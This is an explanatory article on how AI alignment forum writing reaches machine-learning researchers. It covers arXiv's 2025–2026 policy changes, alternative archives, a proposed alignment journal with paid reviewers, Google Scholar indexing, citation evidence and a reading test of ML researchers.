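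arXiv's explanation was that it had too many papers. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes its statement that language models had made papers, especially those without new results, "fast and easy to write". The increase was particularly large in computer science. Many of the new review articles were little more than annotated bibliographies, The Decoder reported, whereas such papers had once been rare and good. Moderators are volunteers and cannot check the quality of each one in depth, so arXiv decided to rely on other people's peer review.

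arXiv presented this as the enforcement of an existing policy. Review articles and position papers had never been among its official content types, and moderators had let them in at their own discretion. That may be an accurate account of the rules, but the change for authors is real. A forum author in 2022 could submit a well-written position paper and hope for a sympathetic moderator, and now needs an acceptance letter.

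Ordinary research papers, including research on the social effects of technology, can still go straight to arXiv. 404 Media corrected an article that had implied arXiv no longer accepted any computer science paper still under review. The Decoder added that arXiv may extend the restriction to other subjects if they get a similar wave of submissions, so submitting an essay to a neighbouring section such as statistics would be an unreliable way around it, even if the moderators there left the essay in place.

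In the discussion that dw64 started, one commenter suggested that language models had either made survey papers irrelevant or ended a useful set of arXiv papers. The second possibility is more worrying for alignment research. A language model can summarise existing papers, but much of the task of converting forum work for ML researchers is explaining arguments in their terms and relating them to research they know, which authors usually do in a survey or position paper.

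Ngo's paper on the alignment problem was on arXiv, and Krueger was recommending it, more than a year before ICLR published a version. If moderators had treated the first version as a position paper and applied the current practice, it could not have appeared on arXiv until it had been accepted for publication. Readers could still have found it on the EA Forum, but there would have been no preprint to recommend or cite before acceptance.

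The new practice also changes the argument about lost research time, because it mostly removes the option of posting conceptual computer science essays as unreviewed preprints. The critic of *Publish or perish* who feared for their research time had objected to the time peer review takes, not to posting preprints. Authors who want an arXiv version must now also do most of what Krueger recommended and accept the delay. Hobbhahn estimated about three months for the fastest ML conferences, assuming the first one accepts the paper.

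### Endorsements and bans in 2026

Two further changes followed in 2026. First, in January, arXiv stopped exempting newcomers with a university email address from the endorsement requirement. People who have already posted in the same section do not need an endorsement. According to Library Learning Space, Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the change as an attempt to stop a rising number of fraudulent submissions. In mathematics, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, authors may also get an automatic endorsement if they have an institutional address and have claimed ownership of a paper that a co-author submitted.

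The change probably affects independent forum authors less than students. Anyone without a university address already had to find an endorser. A doctoral student posting a first paper could previously use a university address instead, but no longer can. Endorsers may therefore receive more requests, and a stranger with an unusual background could find it harder to get an answer.

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit obviously unchecked output from a language model. 404 Media quoted him as writing that if there is indisputable evidence that authors didn't check the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". His examples included references to papers that don't exist and leftover chatbot offers to make changes. CERN Courier (2026) called this a one-strike rule and gave another example, a model's leftover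 instruction to fill in the real numbers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

The ban matters for converting forum posts into papers because language models can now do much of the tedious work. A forum author can ask one to put a post into LaTeX, make the tone more formal and add the missing reference list. arXiv allows such help if authors disclose significant use of it, but holds every named author responsible for the result. The reference list is the riskiest part to delegate, because a model may invent a plausible paper and an author new to the ML literature would have trouble noticing. Academics who put their names on somebody else's conversion take the same risk, so they have good reason to check the references themselves.

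### Which forum posts can still go straight to arXiv

The rules sort forum posts roughly as follows, assuming that the author has already rewritten the post as a paper.

| Kind of post | Can it go straight to arXiv? | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment on a trained model | Yes | Showing what is new compared with earlier ML research |
| Theorem or formal model | Yes | Making it self-contained |
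| Empirical study of AI's effects on people | Yes | Reaching ML readers from cs.CY |
| Criticism of a paper on arXiv | Yes, as a comment | Only one comment per author on each paper |
| Survey of alignment research | Only after peer review | Finding a venue that takes surveys |
| Argument for taking a risk seriously | Only after peer review | Finding reviewers who know the subject |
| Research agenda or list of open problems | Usually not | arXiv does not normally take research proposals |
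| Short idea, or reply to another post | Usually not | Too short, or not research in its own right |

Many forum posts belong to more than one row. Manheim and Garrabrant's paper on Goodhart's law is a taxonomy, which a moderator could call a review, but it would probably still count as research because it contains formal models and does not mainly summarise other people's work. Rice and Manheim's paper on agent foundations is less likely to count, because it sets out the arguments for a research programme and reports no new result. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is original and very thorough, but it looks like a position paper because it argues for a view about a risk.

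Authors can move a paper up the table by adding an experiment or a formal result. Sometimes this will improve the argument. In other cases, the author will spend weeks on a token experiment to satisfy a rule. This is a small example of how academic standards could change what alignment researchers study, as critics of publishing had warned they might.

Peer review is possible for some of these papers. ICML and NeurIPS have both had tracks for position papers, and ICLR accepted Ngo's position paper without having such a track. But conferences judge these papers partly by whether they will interest ML researchers, which is a difficult test for an essay on the foundations of agency. Thorough surveys are often too long for a conference.

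### Other places to put a paper

Authors who post on OSF, as Byrnes did with his series, have to find their own readers. Some specialised archives using OSF's software have become stricter too. SocArXiv, a social science archive, paused new submissions about AI for 90 days because of the number of machine-written papers. It made exceptions for peer-reviewed papers and for empirical social science.

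PhilPapers, an index of philosophy with its own archive, suits work on decision theory, ethics or the nature of agency. Philosophers can find a paper there by subject and judge it by familiar standards. Most ML researchers won't see it, but that may matter little for some alignment essays, because philosophers are better qualified to find their mistakes.

University repositories are the quickest option for researchers who have access to one. After arXiv's announcement, the Stanford Digital Repository invited Stanford's computer scientists to deposit their surveys and position papers there and immediately get a DOI, a permanent identifier for citing a document. Only Stanford authors can do this, which excludes independent researchers, and readers outside the university have little reason to browse the repository for new work on AI.

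These archives all make a paper easier to cite than a forum post, but they lack arXiv's daily listings, and ML researchers don't habitually read them as they do arXiv. If arXiv won't take an essay without review, its author may do best to put a stable version on one of these archives and post it on the forum to reach readers, while looking for a journal or conference.

### The alignment journal

The journal that MacKinlay and Riedel announced in 2026 could become such a venue. Its planners complain that alignment research is scattered among outlets with different failings. They say that review on the forums is uneven, traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the field, ML conferences favour short-term performance gains, and workshops filter submissions badly.

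The planners hope that paying reviewers will make them careful and prompt. One pay scale they have suggested starts at $100 for a review, plus $20 for each page of the paper. An excellent review would earn double. Reviewers would also get $100 for every week by which they beat a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the summary that appears with an accepted paper. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would therefore earn

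$100 + (20 × $20) + $100 = $600.

An excellent review of the same paper, submitted two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500. The planners think about $3,000 per paper is reasonable because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They admit that the payments might look odd to other academics or lead to disputes about quality, and say they will change or scrap them if they have bad effects.

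They tried a simpler version at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on alignment theory, where reviewers could earn up to $500 and each paper cost about $850. The first reports came promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors. When the planners described the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their views on the scheme, so the trial is weak evidence on whether money produces better reviews.

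The summaries, which the planners call reviewer abstracts, are the more interesting experiment for outsiders, because an ordinary abstract gives only the authors' account of their paper. For one ODYSSEY paper, by Abram Demski, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann said that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might be disappointed. He also explained why the paper would still be worth reading for people interested in how to evaluate theories of decision-making. A forum thread might contain the same judgement, but a newcomer would have to find it among the comments and know whose opinion to trust.

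The journal would keep the review discussion confidential and, once it accepts a paper, publish the reviewers' names by default. Authors could ask for changes to the reviewer abstract and withdraw the paper if they could not agree on the wording. The planners had expected arguments over this at ODYSSEY, but there were few. They also intend to let any researcher volunteer to review a submitted paper, which would keep one of the forum's advantages, that people comment because they want to.

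Each article would have a DOI, and the journal would have its own serial number, so Google Scholar and library catalogues could record it. Its advisers include the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Marcus Hutter of DeepMind, who are both known outside the alignment community. The planners hope to publish papers about a month after submission, though they don't expect to manage that at first. The journal seems not to have published any articles yet.

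### Would the journal's approval satisfy arXiv?

Acceptance by the alignment journal should satisfy the wording of arXiv's October 2025 announcement. arXiv asks for acceptance by a journal or conference after peer review, and the alignment journal would provide both, with documentation. The announcement's summary of the practice does not limit authors to well-known journals. But arXiv reserves the right to decline work that a journal has published, and a moderator may hesitate over a new journal that pays its reviewers. The first few submissions will probably show whether arXiv accepts the journal's review. The journal's academic advisers should help, as should its published reviewer abstracts, which would let a moderator see what the reviewers had checked.

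A harder problem is that the journal may reject the papers that most need its approval. Papers reporting experiments or theorems can go on arXiv without it. The essays and surveys that do need it are less certain to be accepted, because the editors plan to start with theoretical and conceptual research and worry that the journal will seem to lack rigor. A careful conceptual paper with a clear argument might be accepted and then posted to arXiv, but a more exploratory one would probably stay on the forum.

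The planners encourage authors to post preprints on arXiv while the journal reviews the paper, as is normal, but a position paper in computer science would have to wait until the journal had accepted it. By then it would already be a citable article, and the arXiv copy would mainly serve to reach ML researchers who had never heard of the journal.

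## What citation records show

If the alignment journal publishes a paper, a DOI will give other researchers a standard way to cite it. Forum posts don't have DOIs, so whether anyone can count their citations depends largely on how Google Scholar's software parses web pages.

### How Google Scholar records a post

Google Scholar compiles its records automatically. Its crawlers follow links to fetch web pages and PDF files, and its parsers extract each work's title, authors, date and references. According to Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, websites should supply these details in metadata tags, lines of code that visitors don't see. A page needs tags for at least the title, one author and the publication date. If any of these is missing, the parser ignores the other tags and uses the layout instead, taking the largest text at the top of the page as the title.

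LessWrong could easily add these tags to its posts. Google's content rules are a bigger obstacle because they require a site to consist mainly of scholarly articles, such as journal papers, technical reports and preprints. News, magazine articles and editorials don't qualify. The Alignment Forum comes closer to meeting this requirement than LessWrong.

Even if Google Scholar lists a post, it may not count the references in it. Its parser looks for a section headed "References" or "Bibliography" that contains formal citations without commentary. Forum posts often lack such a section, so two authors could build on each other's work for years and Google Scholar would record almost none of the citations. LessWrong also records links between posts, called pingbacks, but these aren't formal citations.

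Google Scholar's *Publisher Support* page explains that the service groups versions of a work and combines their citations, which can move the work up considerably in search results. Pages at different addresses count as the same work if their content is very similar, according to *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar*. The LessWrong and Alignment Forum copies of a post should therefore share a record, and so should a preprint with nearly the same text. After a thorough rewrite such as Nanda's, the post and the paper may have separate records, and citations of the post would then not count toward the paper's total.

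arXiv is not the only way into Google Scholar. The guidelines tell individual authors that they can simply put a PDF on their own website, with the title in large type, the authors' names below it and a reference list at the end. The crawler normally finds such a file within several weeks, provided it is no larger than five megabytes. Authors whom arXiv has turned away can therefore still get some of the benefits that JanB predicted for preprints, although they miss out on arXiv's mailings.

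It is hard to tell how many forum posts Google Scholar covers. A search restricted to the EA Forum returned about 48 results, but Google warns webmasters not to use such totals to measure coverage, because it estimates them from a small part of the index and excludes copies that aren't the primary version of a work. It recommends searching for several dozen titles one at a time instead. Nobody seems to have published such a check for LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

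### Requests for citation support

LessWrong's organisers were interested in citability soon after the Alignment Forum launched. One of them described a "stretch goal" for the site's 2018 Review, in which users reassessed that year's posts. The goal was to make LessWrong credible enough for other institutions to cite some of its posts. Possible tests were whether Wikipedia and Google Scholar would treat the site as a valid source.

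People who replied were more hopeful about Google Scholar than about Wikipedia. Anyone can post on LessWrong, so Wikipedia's editors could never treat a post as reliable just because it appeared there, and would have to judge each one separately. Google Scholar is automated, so the right tags might be enough to get posts indexed. One author reported that it had already indexed the Alignment Forum copy of at least one of their posts, though it listed no citations. Another had found that putting papers on PhilPapers made them easier to find on Google Scholar but brought no citations.

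In 2023 a LessWrong user asked for a built-in way to cite posts in academic papers, like the ready-made references on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians. Neel Nanda and gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, discussed the idea in the comments. Generating entries in BibTeX, the reference format used with LaTeX, would be easy. Getting Google Scholar to crawl the posts and include them in its citation data looked harder, and the references would be much less useful without it.

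gwern replied that a small set of tags had been enough to get gwern.net into Google Scholar. gwern had copied them from websites by the physicist Michael Nielsen that were already listed there, and was not sure which of them were necessary. The set includes the three that Google requires. Others, such as "twitter:title", don't belong to any of the tag systems that Google's guidelines name. gwern also merges duplicate records by hand and checks each search result for "gwern" to find papers that use datasets from the site. A forum could generate tags for all its authors, but they would have to do the checking themselves.

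The EA Forum had a similar discussion after users noticed that Google Scholar was listing some of its posts, sometimes under the wrong titles. One of the site's developers was willing to add the tags but worried that Google would treat them as spam, since most of the forum's content isn't academic. A search engine specialist was more than 90 per cent confident that it wouldn't. The specialist also thought that Google Scholar counts ordinary web links as citations, which doesn't match Google's account of how it identifies references. An academic in the thread said the posts were listed because academics had cited them in articles and Google had found the citations.

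The subject came up again some time after the 2023 request, when LessWrong still had no citation tool. A user argued that the inconvenience partly explained why policy reports largely ignore research on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Someone who could approve changes to the site's code thought a citation tool and a PDF export would fit well in each post's menu, and offered to accept the feature if anybody wrote it. Nobody seems to have announced a finished version since.

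Pseudonyms complicate such a tool, because the author field would sometimes contain a username. One participant suggested telling authors that people are more likely to cite them if they use their real names. Science bloggers have also had trouble with metadata. Writing about the science blog archive Rogue Scholar, Fenner (2023) argued that collecting metadata should be as painless as possible because blogs have far fewer resources than journals.

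### Mesa-optimization

The well-known alignment paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) was available as both a forum publication and a preprint from the start. It introduced the term "mesa-optimization" and is about when training will produce a model that is itself an optimizer, and how that model's objective will differ from the loss function used to train it.

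"Risks from Learned Optimization" is available on arXiv, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, according to MIRI's website. Hubinger and four co-authors submitted it to arXiv in June 2019 under Artificial Intelligence (cs.AI). The preprint and the forum posts appeared at about the same time, so there is no earlier period that would show how often people cited the work without the preprint. Hubinger and his co-authors also wrote it as a paper, with an abstract and formal references, before they knew how readers would respond.

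ML researchers outside the alignment community took up the term "mesa-optimization". Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, many of them at Google or ETH Zurich, used it in the title of a 2023 paper, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They suggested that transformers perform well partly because they learn to set up a small learning problem and solve it while processing their input. Hubinger and colleagues had coined the term to describe a danger, but von Oswald and colleagues used it to help explain a model's performance. A citation database would record that the idea had spread, but not that it was being applied to a different question.

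*Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, proposes searching the technical literature for findings that bear on safety in work done for other purposes. Its author wasn't sure whether mesa-optimization is worth worrying about, but pointed to evidence that AI systems can learn an internal process similar to an optimization algorithm. One borrowed use of the term "mesa-optimization" does not show how widely the idea spread, and nobody seems to have counted how often ML papers from outside the alignment community use the term.

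### The logit lens

The 2020 LessWrong post *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist, introduced the "logit lens", a way to see a language model's predictions before it has finished making them. Nostalgebraist never turned the post into a paper.

A model such as GPT-2 passes a list of numbers, or vector, through many layers, and each layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step early. If *h*ᵢ is the vector after layer *i*, the prediction at that layer is

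*p*ᵢ = softmax(*W* · LayerNorm(*h*ᵢ))

LayerNorm rescales the vector, the matrix *W* gives every entry in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model already contains *W* and the LayerNorm settings, so a researcher doesn't have to train anything. For a sentence that begins "The capital of France is", the lens might show a vague guess after the early layers and "Paris" after the later ones.

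The post came with a notebook that let readers run the code. In 2021 nostalgebraist added another that applied the lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

ML researchers cite the logit lens post as they would a paper. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites it as "nostalgebraist, 2020", builds on its method and criticises it in detail. The paper reports that the logit lens is unreliable. It gave implausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and its results could be hard to interpret even when it seemed to work. One reason is that a model may represent the same feature differently in different layers. The paper engages with the post much more closely than a passing reference in an introduction would, and it corrected a forum result in the ML literature.

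The technique has also spread to work that isn't mainly about alignment. An interpretability tool presented at a computational linguistics conference in 2024, with code in a repository belonging to Meta's research division, included the logit lens among its displays. Course notes from a university research group describe the LessWrong post as an anonymous blog post and the first attempt to interpret the inner workings of a model like GPT in this way. *J-Lens*, a 2026 forum report of a failed replication, compares a newer method with the logit lens.

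Some critics in the debate over preprints had predicted that ML researchers would respond to a plain blog post about as well as to a paper. The logit lens partly supports this prediction, since researchers cited it even though it was a pseudonymous post on LessWrong. But the post was unusually easy for outsiders to use. It concerned a model ML researchers already knew, its method took only a few lines of code, and readers did not have to accept any of the community's views about advanced AI. A post about agent foundations would not have these advantages.

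There appears to be no published citation count for either the logit lens or mesa-optimization that gives both a date and a database, which makes a numerical comparison difficult. Google Scholar's totals change constantly and don't separate citations by alignment researchers from citations by others. That separation is especially difficult in interpretability, where many researchers belong to both groups. Both works are also well known, so they don't show how often ML papers cite ordinary forum posts. Measuring that would require a sample of posts that includes forgotten ones.

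*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient (2026)* still cites Manheim and Garrabrant's Goodhart preprint, a converted forum post, eight years after the preprint appeared. That is a respectable lifespan, but one example doesn't show how long the typical converted post keeps being cited.

### What researchers have counted

*Researching Alignment Research*, the most detailed study of where alignment researchers publish, is now four years old. Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, but did not count their citations. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv.

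Software sorted the texts into five clusters by similarity. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), a survey that adopts the scheme, describes them roughly as follows:

- Agent alignment concerns systems trained to carry out complex actions, usually by reinforcement learning.
- Alignment foundations covers theoretical frameworks meant to guide the rest of the field.
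- Tool alignment deals with systems that do not act as agents, such as classifiers and language models.
- AI governance is about the social and political side of the transition to advanced AI.
- Value alignment concerns how systems can learn human preferences and avoid acting against them.

A direct comparison of the two sites is misleading because it would mainly reflect this division between theory and applied work. Most ML researchers do applied work, so they would probably cite the average arXiv paper in this collection more often than the average forum post, even if both had appeared on arXiv.

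The mapping project also shows that a record can mislead. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview*, the forum version, reported an unexpected fall in arXiv publications in recent years. The researchers found that the fall was spurious and corrected the published dataset. Anyone who trusted the original graph might have concluded that alignment researchers were giving up on arXiv.

*Unintentional AI safety research* reports that about half of the respondents to a 2022 survey led by Thibodeau regarded the Alignment Forum as their main platform for sharing research. The forum was evidently still central to the field four years after its launch, but a survey of alignment researchers doesn't show who outside the field was reading their work.

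More recent studies cover mainstream publishing better but forum writing worse. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 in twelve venues in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, so academic conferences clearly publish safety research, broadly defined. But this definition includes subjects such as robustness, and much of the research may owe nothing to LessWrong.

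Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. Their percentages for each group are consistent with this total only if the calculation leaves out authors who work on both subjects or assigns them to one group. Such authors made up 51 per cent of the network, so the two communities may overlap more than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests.

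Roytburg and Miller found that 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics research. Lawrence Chan's two papers with forum authors may have linked the forum and ICLR in a similar way. Moving a post to arXiv may matter less than finding a co-author whom the other community already knows. But Roytburg and Miller did not measure the distance between safety authors and the rest of machine learning.

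The study left out arXiv preprints because they lack peer review and many would reappear as conference papers. It also used co-authorship rather than citations, which it treated as a noisy sign of how researchers receive each other's work. It therefore can't detect a forum post's influence on a conference paper, even if the paper cites the post.

Other bibliometric work has the same gap for different reasons. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of safety papers in their review grew at an increasing rate after 2016, which they attribute partly to the spread of deep learning. Such growth raises citation totals across the field and could easily be mistaken for a benefit of the Alignment Forum, which opened two years after the growth began. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a preregistered plan for two people to code each of at least 30 alignment papers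 from four areas. The plan concerns how researchers test and report their claims, and so far only a pilot with ten papers and one coder has been published.

### Do preprints attract more citations?

Researchers have often found that papers in general attract more citations when they are on arXiv. The study closest to machine learning, *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018), examined 4,392 papers from leading computer science conferences between 2007 and 2016. All of them were on arXiv, but some were posted before the conference accepted them and others after.

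Papers posted early had 65 per cent more citations in the calendar year after the conference. Feldman and colleagues adjusted for the venue, how long the paper had been on arXiv and the standing of its most influential author. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 41 to 94 per cent, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance. When they counted only influential citations, such as those from papers that refer to the work at least three times, the difference was 75 per cent.

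Authors' reputations were more strongly associated with citations than early posting was. Feldman and colleagues measured reputation by h-index. An author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Papers with an author in the highest tenth had about 2.9 times as many citations as papers with an author in the lowest tenth. A newcomer from a forum probably won't make up for that difference by posting a preprint.

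The 65 per cent figure also does not measure the effect of converting forum posts into papers. Every paper in the study had passed peer review at a major conference, and every one eventually reached arXiv. The study compares early with late posting, so it cannot show what would have happened to a paper that stayed off arXiv, let alone to a web essay. Confident authors may post their best work early, and Feldman and colleagues warn that their result is not causal, because they had no measure of a paper's quality.

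Studies in other fields compare articles with and without preprints, which is closer to the choice a forum author faces:

| Papers studied | Difference in citations | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science conferences, early or late on arXiv | 65% more for early posting | No measure of quality |
| Four mathematics journals, on arXiv or not | 35% more for arXiv | Better papers may go on arXiv |
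| Three journals, with or without a preprint | About 50% to 150% more with a preprint | A few prolific authors wrote many of the preprints |

The last row comes from *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013). Three authors accounted for 47 of the preprints in that study, so some of the advantage may be due to those authors rather than to arXiv. The study lists self-selection as a possible explanation, since authors may deposit only their best papers, or better authors may be more likely to use arXiv.

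In mathematics, articles that authors put on arXiv after publication averaged 4.2 citations, against 2.6 for those they posted beforehand, the opposite of the pattern in computer science. This is evidence that early access is not the main reason for the advantage. If it were, earlier posting should help in every field. Feldman and colleagues also cite Henk Moed's research on condensed-matter physics, which found a strong bias towards better papers and some benefit from early access, but no effect from making papers free to read. Forum posts are already free and appear immediately, so converting them to papers would add neither advantage.

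Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) controlled for quality more carefully when they tested whether posting a paper on arXiv before review improved its chances of acceptance at ICLR between 2018 and 2022. They used citations as a second outcome, which should depend on a paper's quality but, ideally, not on early posting. If papers posted early are also cited more, the researchers can use that difference to correct for quality. They found that early posting may have a small effect on acceptance, and that the effect did not differ significantly between well-known and lesser-known authors.

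This study can't settle whether preprints increase citations, because its method works best if early posting has no effect on citations. If JanB was right that a preprint attracts citations by itself, Elazar and colleagues counted part of arXiv's effect as quality.

### How selection can imitate a benefit

JanB and Dan Hendrycks both wanted authors to convert only their best posts, which is sensible advice but makes its results hard to measure. Suppose that there are 100 forum posts and that authors convert ten of them. A strong post earns 20 citations and a weak one earns 2, whatever the format, so conversion has no effect at all. Authors mostly pick strong posts to convert:

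| | Strong posts | Weak posts | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted (10) | 8 | 2 | (8 × 20 + 2 × 2) ÷ 10 = 16.4 |
| Not converted (90) | 18 | 72 | (18 × 20 + 72 × 2) ÷ 90 = 5.6 |

The converted posts average almost three times as many citations, even though conversion had no effect. Comparing only strong posts would show 20 citations in both groups, but real posts aren't labeled by strength.

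Karma would be a poor substitute. In this example, suppose that 75 per cent of strong posts and 25 per cent of weak ones have high karma. Among high-karma posts, the converted ones would still average about 18.6 citations and the others about 9.7. Matching on karma would reduce the false difference only from 10.8 to 8.9 citations, because many of the unconverted posts with high karma are weak ones that happened to be popular. Karma also reflects the taste of forum readers, which may differ from what ML researchers want to cite.

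A simple comparison could also hide a real benefit of conversion if authors convert posts that forum readers ignored, hoping for a better audience elsewhere. But reports from Manheim, Nanda and others suggest that authors usually convert work they value highly, so the comparison is more likely to overstate the benefit.

### A fairer comparison

A better study would follow the same posts before and after conversion. *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (2019) uses a similar approach to estimate how much a journal adds to a paper's citations. A paper's appeal affects citations of both the preprint and the published article. The journal can affect only citations of the published article, because citations made before publication can't depend on where the paper later appears. Preprint citations therefore measure the paper's appeal without the journal's influence.

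For a forum post, the citations it received before conversion could do the same job. Researchers would also need a group of similar posts that stayed on the forum, because the whole field is growing. Suppose that converted posts went from 3 citations a year to 9, while similar unconverted posts went from 3 to 5 over the same period. The estimated effect of conversion would be

(9 − 3) − (5 − 3) = 4 citations a year,

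and not the 6 that a simple before-and-after comparison suggests. The estimate would still be too high if authors tended to convert posts just as interest in them was rising.

Converting a post into a preprint also changes how well databases record its citations. If ML papers cite a post three times a year, but Google Scholar recognises only one of those citations before there is a preprint and all three afterwards, the recorded count triples even though the work is cited no more often. To avoid this, researchers could search the full text of ML papers for the post's title, web address and author, using the same search before and after conversion.

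Few forum posts that became arXiv papers suit a before-and-after comparison. The Goodhart paper followed Garrabrant's post too quickly to leave much of a "before" period. Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is a better candidate because it reached arXiv much later than the forum. Nanda's paper is less suitable because the revision changed far more than the format.

A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. Feldman and colleagues invited conference organisers to choose at random which papers, from authors who agreed to take part, would go on arXiv early. A forum version could recruit perhaps 100 authors who want to convert a post, pay for help with a randomly chosen half of the conversions, and compare the two groups a few years later. Citation counts are so uneven that one highly cited paper could distort a smaller trial. Since October 2025, arXiv's rules have made it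 impractical to include most surveys and position papers, so the results would apply mainly to experiments and formal research.

Either study should sort the citing papers by author before anyone looks at the totals. Anyone who has posted on the Alignment Forum or worked for an alignment organisation would count as an insider, and papers written by insiders and outsiders together would need their own category. Without this step, a large increase in citations could be mistaken for new interest from machine-learning researchers, even if it came entirely from alignment researchers who had already read the post and now had a more convenient reference for it. Nobody appears to have published a matched, before-and-after or randomised comparison of forum posts and their arXiv versions.

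## What surveys and reading tests of machine-learning researchers show

Surveys and reading tests can show how ML researchers react to alignment writing and what puts them off, which citation counts cannot. Vael Gates interviewed almost a hundred ML researchers about the risks of AI in early 2022. Gates and Collin Burns, an ML researcher, then ran a small reading test and published the results that December.

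### Eight texts and 28 readers

Gates and Burns selected people at random from the 2021 authors of three leading ML conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They mostly picked short texts meant for ML researchers, with a few of other kinds for comparison, and about 28 people rated each one. Participants gave every text three scores from 1 to 7, for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Overall, the texts ranked as follows:

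| Place | Text | Where it appeared | Reading session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* | His own blog | 2nd, 30 minutes |
| 2 | Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* | Recorded talk with transcript | 6th, 45 minutes |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | Blog of a New York University research group | 1st, 30 minutes shared with Russell |
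| 4 | John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | Alignment Forum | 7th, 15 minutes |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | Edge, an online essay magazine | 1st, shared with Bowman |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI alignment* | Recorded talk with transcript | 5th, 30 minutes |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | Cold Takes, another writer's blog | 4th, 30 minutes |
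| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | Recorded talk with transcript | 3rd, 30 minutes |

Gates and Burns treated second and third place as roughly tied, and fourth and fifth as well. Researchers willing to spend three and a half hours in sessions on AI safety are probably more open to it than their colleagues, even though the invitations went out at random.

Cotra's essay came seventh overall, but readers found it about as informative as the texts by Christiano, Schulman and Russell. They liked it less than Schulman's and Russell's texts, and agreed with it less. Of the three scores, informativeness is the closest to legibility, since a reader can follow an argument and still reject it. Only Carlsmith's talk was rated clearly less informative than the rest.

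Small differences in the ranking mean little. A commenter on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* compared the average liking scores for the top two texts, 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates, each with a standard error of 0.2. If readers in general liked the two equally, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 29 per cent of the time. The commenter's test assumed that different people had rated each text, but the same people rated both. A test that compared each reader's two scores could be more sensitive, but on these rounded figures the gap would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only if the two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.73 or higher.

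In their written answers, readers repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fears, and wanted authors to be realistic instead of speculative. None of the recurring complaints in the published summary was about missing reference lists, informal layout or lack of peer review.

### Format and the other explanations

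The pilot cannot show whether ML researchers prefer papers to posts, because none of the eight texts was a preprint. A series of blog posts came first in the results and Carlsmith came last. His report on power-seeking AI was already on arXiv, but Gates and Burns wanted short material, so participants instead watched the first 37 minutes of a talk about it or read the transcript.

The test does show that researchers aren't necessarily put off by a web page. Readers gave their highest scores to a blog, and they rated Schulman's post, the only one of the eight pieces published on the Alignment Forum, about as highly as Russell's magazine essay. Cotra's essay, also on a blog, scored badly, so the type of website doesn't explain the ranking. Gates and Burns still recommended more published technical papers that people could forward to researchers. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow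 from this test, which included no papers.

Length explains very little of the ranking. The Steinhardt and Carlsmith readings were both 30 minutes long and finished at opposite ends. The longest item came second, and the shortest came fourth. Because Gates and Burns excluded long texts, the result does not show how ML researchers would react to a report of a hundred pages or more.

The authors' standing in machine learning fits the order better. Steinhardt and Bowman were professors working on machine learning, Schulman had co-founded OpenAI, and Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook. Cotra and Carlsmith, at the bottom, worked for the funder Open Philanthropy. Christiano is an exception, because he had done well-known ML research at OpenAI but came sixth. Gates is another, with a doctorate in neuroscience, according to Stanford's *Vael Gates* page. Gates's talk reported what ML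 researchers had said in interviews, which may have made up for a lack of standing in the field. Readers also knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them. Gates doubted that this made much difference, because participants seemed happy to criticise the talk.

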